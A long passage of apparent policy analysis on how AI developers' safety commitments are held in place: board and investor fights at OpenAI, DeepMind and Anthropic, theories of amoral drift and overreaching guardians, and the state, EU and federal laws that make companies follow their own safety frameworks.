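Microsoft's offer also meant that employees had little to lose by signing. An employee who quits alone gives up a salary and perhaps the shares. But if most colleagues were about to leave, the shares would be worth little anyway, and signers had another job waiting. Because even an employee who shared the board's worries might have signed, the letter is weak evidence of what the staff thought about safety, though it is good evidence that they could act together very quickly.

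Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company die. One of them replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." This may have been legally correct, since the directors answered to the mission and not to investors. But if they had destroyed the company, its researchers would have continued similar work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board oversaw it.

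The directors gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except Adam D'Angelo left or agreed to leave, and Microsoft later got a non-voting observer seat on the board. The nonprofit kept its legal powers, but its new directors knew that most of their predecessors had lost their seats after using them.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, never obtained the powers that OpenAI's board lost. Google bought it in 2014. Its founders later spent years seeking more independence, as Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. Among other ideas, they proposed a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google rejected the idea, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

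Google owned and funded DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019. That year its parent waived a debt of £1.1 billion. The founders had some leverage because they and their researchers were hard to replace. But if they had left, they would have had to leave their existing work with Google and find money and computing power on that scale elsewhere.

Timing explains part of the difference from Ben & Jerry's. Its directors bargained while Unilever still needed their agreement to the purchase. DeepMind's founders asked for a new structure when Google already owned the company and gave up nothing by refusing. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which made a separation even harder.

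### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has kept its commitment in its dispute with the American government, though doing so has seriously harmed the company. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Defense Department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's only formal power was a supplier's right to set its terms of sale.

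In February 2026 the government threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, compel the company under the Defense Production Act, and designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused to drop the two limits. The designation restricts the use of a supplier's products in defense work. Dario Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

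The courts have so far split on the designation, which the government made under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found the designation under one law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

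The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer needs some ability of this kind to enforce limits on how customers use a model, or to correct the model when it misbehaves. If other courts follow this reasoning, having the technical means to keep a safety promise could count against a company that wants to sell to the government.

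Anthropic has kept its two limits, but it lost federal business and became involved in an expensive legal fight. Yet eight weeks after the appeals court ruled against it, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The government could make the commitment costly, but not enough to threaten the company's survival. A smaller developer that depended on defense contracts might have had to give in.

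Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's demand, so the company's character can't explain both decisions. A pause would have stopped its main business for an unknown time, while the two limits affected a small part of its sales. The limits were also clear enough for anyone to notice if the company gave way, and Amodei himself wanted to keep them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not need to force the decision on him, so the case provides little evidence about whether the trustees could hold the company to a limit that its chief executive wanted to drop.

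### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a company, planning to raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by polluting more. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still accept the offer, because one person's shares hardly affect whether the bid succeeds.

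Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. If her shares have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, her responsibility for it will count for about 10 cents in her decision, and a premium of a few dollars will persuade her to sell. Directors who foresee this may make the company pollute before a bidder does. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize the share price.

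*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts this theory to AI companies, which had few dispersed shareholders in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had both shielded their boards from investors, but they had also paid their staff, and sometimes their suppliers, in shares. The chapter calls these staff and suppliers "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with a board can vote or sell, while a superstakeholder can withdraw labor or computing power that the company cannot replace.

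Paying employees in shares also changes what they want. Those who receive only a salary have reason to prefer a stable company, since a reckless one may collapse and leave them jobless. Those who own shares gain far more if a risky product succeeds, and skilled AI researchers can easily find another job if it fails. On this view, guardians will do too little about safety because they will either avoid fights with staff and suppliers or lose those fights, as OpenAI's board did.

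The chapter suggests tying part of employees' pay to safety. For example, staff could receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Someone independent, such as Anthropic's trustees, would have to measure the results. But harm may not appear until long after the three years end, and few recruits will wait 15 years for their pay. To raise cash for pay, the company could also sell bonds that convert into shares if it abandons its mission. Conversion would dilute the existing owners' stakes, which gives them a reason to protect the mission. But it would be difficult to find enough investors who would accept a low return for the sake of the public.

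Anthropic's share sale gave it the dispersed shareholders that Hart and Zingales had in mind in their theory, but the founders' special votes make a hostile takeover very hard. Amazon's and Google's lack of votes does not weaken any leverage they have as suppliers of computing power.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they focus more on the danger that guardians will go too far. Investors can't replace a fully protected guardian, and the guardian gets no bonus or share gains for serving humanity well. Such a guardian may therefore take drastic action that harms investors and also defeats the mission. Their examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left. They think Hershey and Novo Nordisk have avoided such conflicts because the bodies that control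 those companies benefit from profits.

Gadinis (2026) argues in lecture slides on AI companies that a legal form can give guardians more discretion without guiding how they use it. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but their founding documents didn't help them predict how staff would react or decide whether waiting, negotiating or explaining their reasons would better serve safety.

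Fried and Reiter therefore favor a stockholder override like Anthropic's. They expect guardians to avoid extreme decisions if they know that a supermajority of stockholders can dismiss them, so stockholders should seldom have to use the override. They acknowledge that it also makes the guardians less able to pursue the mission, and so more likely to do too little.

They doubt that investors would use an override while humanity was really in danger. This is the weakest part of their argument, because in a real dispute people would disagree about whether the danger existed. The trustees might see a threat in test results that the company could not publish, while investors saw only a delayed product and a falling share price. Investors could then override the trustees in the sincere but mistaken belief that there was no danger.

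### How well the theories fit the cases

The two theories are partly compatible, because each describes part of what happened at OpenAI. The directors took a drastic step without preparing for the reaction, and then people with money at stake forced them to retreat. The theories disagree more about the remedy. A company should depend less on people who want profits above all if drift is the main danger, and make its guardians easier to remove if the main danger is overreach.

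A formal power to override the board would have added little at OpenAI, where staff and investors reversed the firing of Sam Altman within five days without one and forced out most of the directors. Unilever didn't need one either to keep Ben & Jerry's ice cream on sale in Israel in 2022. A formal override might still be useful because it provides an orderly procedure and lets guardians know in advance how far they can go. But people who control the staff, the money or the product already have other ways to stop a guardian, so an override gives more power to those who may need it least.

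The evidence for both theories is thin. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians could overrule investors and had a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests, and they count two as failures. Even if each such arrangement had only a 20% chance of failing, at least two of three independent cases would fail about 10% of the time. The guardians' powers also differed greatly among the three companies. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's version has not yet been tested, and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

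We also mostly see the fights that became public. A guardian who quietly persuades management to delay a product leaves little evidence, and so does one who gives up. More cases of the first kind would make guardians look better than they do in Fried and Reiter's account, while more of the second would support the theory of drift. Ben & Jerry's directors seem to have had at least one success before 2021, involving the Waterbury factory, but we know of it mainly from their own complaint.

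Whether the Ben & Jerry's decision was self-defeating also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the board had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept renewing his license and selling in the settlements. The dispute turned that renewable license into permanent rights, which was a loss for the directors. But Zinger did not receive the English trademarks, and the directors obtained money for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may also have cared more about taking a public stand than about stopping the sales.

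The OpenAI board's motives for dismissing Altman remain disputed. Its public reason was that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Reports also described personal tensions, worries that he was moving too fast, and a quarrel with one director, Helen Toner, over a paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. If safety was only a small part of the reason, the episode is better evidence of how hard it is for any board to dismiss a popular founder than of how guardians pursue a mission. The staff's motives are just as uncertain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* admits that its account of them is speculative, and many employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty or because the board would not explain itself.

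Staff do not always push a company towards profit. Google's employees protested against its Pentagon contract in 2018, and the company gave up part of a profitable business as a result. What employees will accept depends on who joined the company and what they believed they were joining, as well as on how it pays them.

Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon fits neither theory well. Amodei and his colleagues own shares worth billions, yet they accepted a serious loss, which counts against a simple version of amoral drift. The refusal did not obviously defeat its purpose either, since the limits still stand. But the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, so Anthropic alone could not determine what the military would do with AI. Fried and Reiter make the same point about guardians, arguing that if only one or two companies have them, others will take the opportunities those companies give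 up.

### The levers that remain

No certificate of incorporation could have removed the leverage that decided these four disputes. A company can weaken some of it in advance.

| Lever | Where it mattered | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can leave | OpenAI, November 2023 | Less pay in shares; a board that explains its reasons |
| Owners and suppliers can withhold money or computing power | DeepMind; the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | An endowment; several suppliers |
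| Whoever runs the business controls its assets | Ben & Jerry's, 2022 | A guardian's veto over licenses and transfers |
| A government can exclude or compel a company | Anthropic, 2026 | Independent courts; other customers |

Staff are the hardest to bind because a company can't forbid its researchers to take what they know to another employer, even if it forbids its directors to sell the model weights. Guardians can still influence whether people want to leave. Secrecy helped OpenAI's directors dismiss Altman, but it also made it harder to keep him out. They told staff little beyond a brief statement about candor, even as the pressure grew. If they had documented specific safety concerns, consulted senior researchers and found a successor whom the staff respected, fewer people might have signed the letter threatening to leave.

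Suppliers of money and computing power have similar leverage. A guardian's own budget can keep it working, but would cover very little of the cost of training a leading model. Several suppliers are better than one, though they may all be investors who want the same launch. A developer would also need software that can run on each supplier's chips, which takes time to build and is easy to postpone until a dispute has begun.

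A veto over licenses would have given Ben & Jerry's directors a stronger case in 2022, but they would also have needed the right to sue, money for the lawsuit and time to stop the transfer before it took effect. They sued after Unilever had closed the deal. A late injunction could be worthless for model weights, because a company that had already received them could not reliably prove that it had deleted every copy.

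A government can override even a united company because it can change the law. But different parts of a government may disagree, as the two courts did over Anthropic. A state can also use its power to support a commitment, as California and Delaware did at OpenAI.

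## Laws and public agreements that hold companies to their own policies

California's agreement with OpenAI binds only that company. A month earlier, on 29 September 2025, the state had enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires every large developer of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each developer writes its own framework, but breaking a promise made in it is illegal, and the state's attorney general can sue.

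Letting companies write their own policies avoids fixing tests in the statute that may become outdated, but it also lets each company decide how much to promise. This approach was also politically easier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### What California, New York and the European Union require

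The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on a comparison of the laws by METR (2026). "Operations" are the individual calculations a developer's computers perform to train a model.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions |
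| Documents | A public framework, and a public report with each new model | As in California, but with a more detailed framework | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Changing the policy | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Broadly as in California | Record the change and the reasons, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days |
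| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, while New York will require reports within 72 hours.

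Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can make rules as well as enforce them. The regulator could probably use regulations to settle some questions that California would have to settle in court. According to BillTrack50, large developers will also help fund the office that administers the law, which should make it harder to deprive the office of funding.

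The EU's AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other means. A company that withdrew from the Code would have to do the same, and all its duties under the Act would remain.

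The European duties are also more substantive, because a developer must reduce the most serious risks and justify to the AI Office its judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can restrict or recall a model as well as fine the company.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking whether companies obey their own frameworks. From 1 January 2028, its SB 315 will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers only procedure, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without judging whether the tests were any good.

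A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law omits the audit requirement.

### Deleting a safeguard in California

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a weapon. The company decides the tests take too long and deletes the promise on 1 March.

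| Date | What the company does | Is it lawful under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Releases a model without the outside test | No, because the promise still applies |
| 1 March | Deletes the promise | Yes |
| 10 March | Releases another model without the test | Probably |
| 31 March | Reaches the deadline for publishing the new framework and a justification | Missing the deadline is a violation |

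SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from weakening its framework. The company must still describe how it approaches outside assessment, but it could write that it will use outsiders when it sees fit. The release on 10 March is probably lawful, but the statute doesn't specify whether a company can rely on a revision it hasn't published yet, so a cautious company would publish the revision first. In either case, the company must issue a report with the new model that discloses how far outsiders were involved, so an attentive reader could notice the missing test before the end of the month.

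Under SB 53, no one has to approve a company's justification for weakening its policy, and the statute sets no standard for it. A company that dropped some tests could presumably say they were slowing it down. But it can't make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If it wrote that the tests had no scientific value while its executives were telling one another that the real concern was a rival's upcoming launch, the attorney general could sue over the explanation.

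A company might also avoid giving a justification by treating the change as minor, since the duty applies only to a "material modification". The law does not define that term, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Deleting a whole test is surely material, but replacing "will" with "may", or narrowing what counts as a new model, could have the same effect while looking like an edit for clarity.

SB 53 would protect safeguards better if it required companies to publish changes before making them. Under the current law, the public may not learn of a change until 30 days after the company has begun to act on it. OpenAI already has to notify two states before it makes some changes to its governance.

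The penalty is also small. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Penalties could add up over several violations, but the statute doesn't explain how to count them. Only the attorney general can sue, and he has to find out about the breach first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

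Deleting the test could itself be unlawful in Europe if the same company sold its models there and the remaining safeguards left too much risk. A developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to $600 million. But the AI Office would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under the Act, which is harder than comparing its conduct with its own written promise.

### A separate document for the law

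A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept their voluntary policy and written a separate document to satisfy the law.

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI systems that sabotage its work or escape its control. The framework also sets out capability tiers and explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

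Anthropic said it was keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separate so that the policy could remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is a reasonable aim, since a company would publish fewer ambitions if it had to treat them all as legal duties.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies. Two months later, it dropped its best-known commitment, the promise to pause. That promise was in the RSP, so SB 53's requirement to justify a change apparently didn't apply. Anthropic still explained its decision at length, but a less forthcoming company could have made the same change without explaining it.

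OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI (2026) described it as applying the relevant parts of the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to specific legal obligations. The table compares the two documents.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for the law) |
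|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest capability level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express promise to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents and any model at the Critical level | Covers some, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
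| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, but must stay more protective than the rival | No such clause |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

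The most important omission from the legal document is the commitment to stop development. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, its highest tier is defined in almost the same words as the Critical level in the voluntary document, but only the voluntary document commits OpenAI to stopping development at that point. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, that commitment was therefore outside the framework that California can enforce.

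Not For Private Gain called the Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version and said it cast serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever it left out. The table only partly supports this criticism. The voluntary promise on outside testing was already heavily qualified. OpenAI also firmly promised in the legal document not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The laws also made the company address smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than it had chosen to cover. The same happened at Anthropic, whose legal document covers nuclear and radiological weapons while the current RSP does not.

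Splitting the documents still makes it harder to hold a company to its more demanding promises. Before the split, critics claimed that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute also concerned whether it had followed the Preparedness Framework. Such a claim is harder to make when a separate, vaguer document is the binding one.

The law partly covers the voluntary document, because SB 53 bans any misleading statement by a developer about managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general could have sued if OpenAI had published the promise to halt while planning to ignore it, but would have a harder time if OpenAI had meant the promise and later changed its mind.

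Lawmakers could discourage companies from splitting their promises in this way by requiring the legal framework to include every safety commitment a company advertises. Some companies would then advertise fewer commitments. A list of minimum safeguards would avoid that, but lawmakers would again have to decide which safeguards to include.

### Employees who report a breach

Outsiders will miss many violations, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on safety incidents for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel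 and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

This protection is stronger for promises in the legal framework than for voluntary ones. An engineer who reports a skipped test that the company had promised in its legal framework needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. If the promise was in the voluntary policy, the engineer may need reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, which is much harder to judge from one skipped test. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had recommended making it illegal for a lab to lie about compliance with its framework, partly because existing whistleblower protections would then apply.

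However, the special protections leave out contractors, who do a good deal of testing, and California's list of permitted recipients for disclosures doesn't include journalists. Illinois may protect disclosures to journalists, since one of its new provisions doesn't specify a recipient.

### Misleading customers and investors

Older laws against deception apply to a company's safety claims even where no AI statute does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order.

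The FTC has also objected to changes of policy. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for applying a looser privacy policy to information that customers had supplied under a stricter one. This reasoning would be difficult to extend to AI safety, because Gateway's customers had relied on the old policy when they gave the company their information, whereas the people a safety framework protects have mostly never bought anything from the developer.

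State consumer law can be more powerful than SB 53. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies partly on consumer law, and the remedies the state wants could cost the company far more than $1 million.

A false safety claim carries more legal risk for a developer that has sold shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a developer sold a billion shares at $80, and the discovery of a false safety claim in the registration statement reduced the price to $60, investors could claim up to $20 billion. That is 20,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The company could reduce the damages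 by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

But this law punishes false statements, and a broken promise is not necessarily a false statement. "Outside experts test every model before release" is a statement of fact, and the company can be liable if it isn't true. "We intend to have outside experts test every model" is false only if the company didn't intend to do so when it made the statement. Vague promises carry even less legal risk for the company. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its publicized ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational.

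Lawyers preparing a share sale usually recommend a warning that the company may change its safety policies at any time. This warning is honest and useful to investors, but the company can also cite it later to justify weakening those policies.

Securities law is also an awkward way to enforce a safety promise, because investors can recover only what they have lost. It works best when a safety failure also costs investors a lot of money. If a company dropped an expensive safeguard and its share price rose, its shareholders would have no damages to claim, however much danger the public faced.

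### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

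Dates make promises easier to check. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask which companies have named an auditor. But the deadline for naming auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so companies will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will have to check. A company could meet its deadline with a short contract for a narrow review.

The Accord is also easier to undo than a statute. The president who signed it can lose interest or excuse a company without a court's approval, and a later president may not care about it. Companies also had a mixed record of keeping the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023.

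The federal government can pressure a company without a statute, as its treatment of Anthropic showed. Fear of losing contracts might well keep companies to the Accord. But officials can use the same pressure to make a company abandon a safety commitment, as the Pentagon tried to do. The Accord will last longer if companies sign multi-year auditing contracts that let the auditors publish their findings.

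### How durable the laws are

A developer's board can't repeal a statute. In California, repeal takes both houses of the legislature and ordinarily the governor's signature, and the debate is public. The legal duty to have a framework and follow it is therefore much more durable than anything in the framework itself.

But lawmakers weakened these statutes before they took effect. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists late changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. Those changes brought the act closer to California's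 weaker law.

Governments can postpone a statutory deadline if enough of them want more time, as the European Union did with some duties that were already law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that moved the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment seems not to have delayed the duties of frontier developers, since METR updated its comparison a day after the amendment took effect and still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

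The greatest threat to the American laws is a federal override, since Congress can displace state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter if an agency wanted a model without some of its usual safeguards.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to act.

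The companies also want a national law for reasons besides escaping regulation, such as that following one set of rules is cheaper than following four. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a "reverse federalism" that would write the recent state laws into a federal one. Anthropic went further that month in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough and that governments needed a more substantial role.

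A federal law could make these duties more durable, because undoing it would take the House, the Senate and usually the president. If the law sets only minimum requirements, states can still add stricter rules, such as Illinois's audits. But if it bars states from going further, it would remove every state's stricter rules at once and prevent other states from trying something better. Having three separate state laws gives some protection if one state weakens or repeals its own, but none against a federal law that overrides all three.

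If Congress canceled SB 53, European law would still apply. OpenAI wrote a single document for California and Europe, so it would still need much of that document. The public might see less of it, since the Code requires companies to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. A company could also avoid the European duties for a particular model by not offering it in Europe.

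On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

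Imprecise drafting may explain the override, but the requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe looks deliberate. One argument for it is that officials with a lower burden of proof could block models for political reasons, and Anthropic had recently experienced how the government treats a company it dislikes. But in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where no one can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, a government that had to prove imminent danger would usually lose. The regulators Amodei asked for six weeks later would not have to prove that a danger was imminent.

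## Whether rules adopted early bind later boards and investors

Until governments decide who may stop an AI developer from releasing a model, much depends on rules the companies adopted early on. Founders can often set up a mission guardian easily before outside investors arrive, but it is less clear whether the guardian will still restrain directors and investors who join ten years later and never agreed to the arrangement.

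### How an early start could help

Investors who join later can read a published rule and offer less for their shares because of it. If they get that discount, they have little reason to call the rule unfair. Suppose a start-up would be worth $1 billion without a guardian, and there is a 5% chance that the guardian will block a product that makes up 20% of the company's value. The expected loss is 1%, or $10 million, so someone buying a tenth of the company might ask for $1 million off the price.

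But the discount gives the investor no reason to keep the rule. If the company is worth $100 billion when the product is ready, deleting the rule could save stockholders $20 billion, and those who bought at the discount would gain as much as anyone. For the rule to last, someone must still be able to refuse to delete it.

A company's owners give up little when they grant someone a veto over future products before the company has any. Afterwards, they need the holder's consent to take the veto back, so the rule lasts whether the holder is a trustee who cares about the mission or a manager who wants to keep a job.

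Early rules also affect who joins. A company with a strict safety policy may attract employees and directors who would resist weakening it, but rapid growth can dilute their influence. If a company doubles its staff every year for five years, at most about 3% of its employees will have been there at the start. Later hires may have joined for the mission or for the shares. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the nonprofit's directors.

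A rule becomes harder for a company to abandon if rivals and lawmakers copy it. Eleven other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and California now requires large developers to have one. Anthropic can still rewrite its framework, but it can't lawfully stop having one. Copying did less to preserve the most demanding part of the early frameworks, the promise to pause, which the leading companies have weakened or dropped.

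Early agreement may also be easier because nobody yet knows whom a rule will hurt. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people who are unsure of their future positions have reason to accept constitutional rules that are fair to everyone. Anthropic's first major investors accepted a plan for a committee that would not choose a director for two years. When DeepMind asked for independence, by contrast, Google knew what it would be giving up.

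The argument fits companies less well than constitutions, because an investor knows he will want a return, while a citizen may not know whether she will be in the majority or the minority in 20 years. The investor is unsure only whether safety and profit will ever seriously conflict. If he thinks a conflict is unlikely, he will readily accept a guardian, and may be more annoyed as a result when the guardian uses its powers.

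### Why each funding round can reopen the bargain

Investors usually fund start-ups in stages, and at each stage they can ask for changes. According to Fried and Reiter, Gad Weiss, who studies how AI start-ups structure themselves, notes that venture investors can use this leverage to make a company give safety a lower priority. Technology companies with influence over a start-up can do the same, and so can an indispensable founder. By the later rounds, the parties know much more about what they would give up by keeping the rule.

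Even a small risk in each funding round adds up. If each round carries a 10% chance that an investor will force the company to drop a rule, the rule has a 53% chance of surviving six rounds. At 5% a round, its chance of surviving all six is 74%.

A company that investors are competing to fund can refuse such demands, or even strengthen its rules. Anthropic strengthened its rules in 2023, when it created the trust's special shares at the close of its Series C round. It wanted the trust's power to grow gradually because it thought that young companies often work best with simple governance and that checks matter more once a company has a large effect on society.

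Founders can also change the rules they adopted early. Under the terms Anthropic set out for its 2026 share sale, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly and helps nominate a fourth. But nobody can appoint or remove that fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders were expected to control, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor who has lectured on AI companies' governance, told the AP that the trust might therefore be unable to remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's 2023 announcement said the trust would eventually elect a majority and did not mention this condition. If the company added the condition later, the trust kept a nominal majority but lost some control over the fourth seat, which it needs for that majority.

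### What start-ups kept from their founders

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies provides unusually good evidence on how long founders' choices last. In the mid-1990s, its researchers began studying Silicon Valley technology firms that had at least ten employees and were mostly no more than ten years old. They asked each founder about their original plans for attracting, selecting and supervising staff, and asked the current chief executive the same questions about the present.

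The researchers identified five models of employment from the answers. In the "commitment" model, for example, a company hires people who fit its culture, hopes they will feel they belong, and relies on colleagues to keep one another in line. In the "engineering" model, it hires for specific skills and uses interesting work to attract people.

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, found that the founder and chief executive described the same type of model at 94 of 156 firms (60%). However, 48 of these 94 were in a leftover category because their answers fit none of the study's five models. Of the 86 firms whose founders described one of the five, 46 (53%) kept it. No law or contract stopped the others from changing, so the 53% gives a rough idea of how often a founding choice survives its first several years through habit and preference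 alone.

Changing the model seems to have made firms more likely to fail. Of the 154 firms followed until June 2001, 28 failed, and those that had changed their model failed at about three times the rate of otherwise similar firms. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference if the model stayed the same. Changing the model did not significantly affect a firm's chance of going public, but it did seem to affect the firm's value afterwards. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that had changed their model without hiring an outside chief executive grew in value about 5% a month more slowly.

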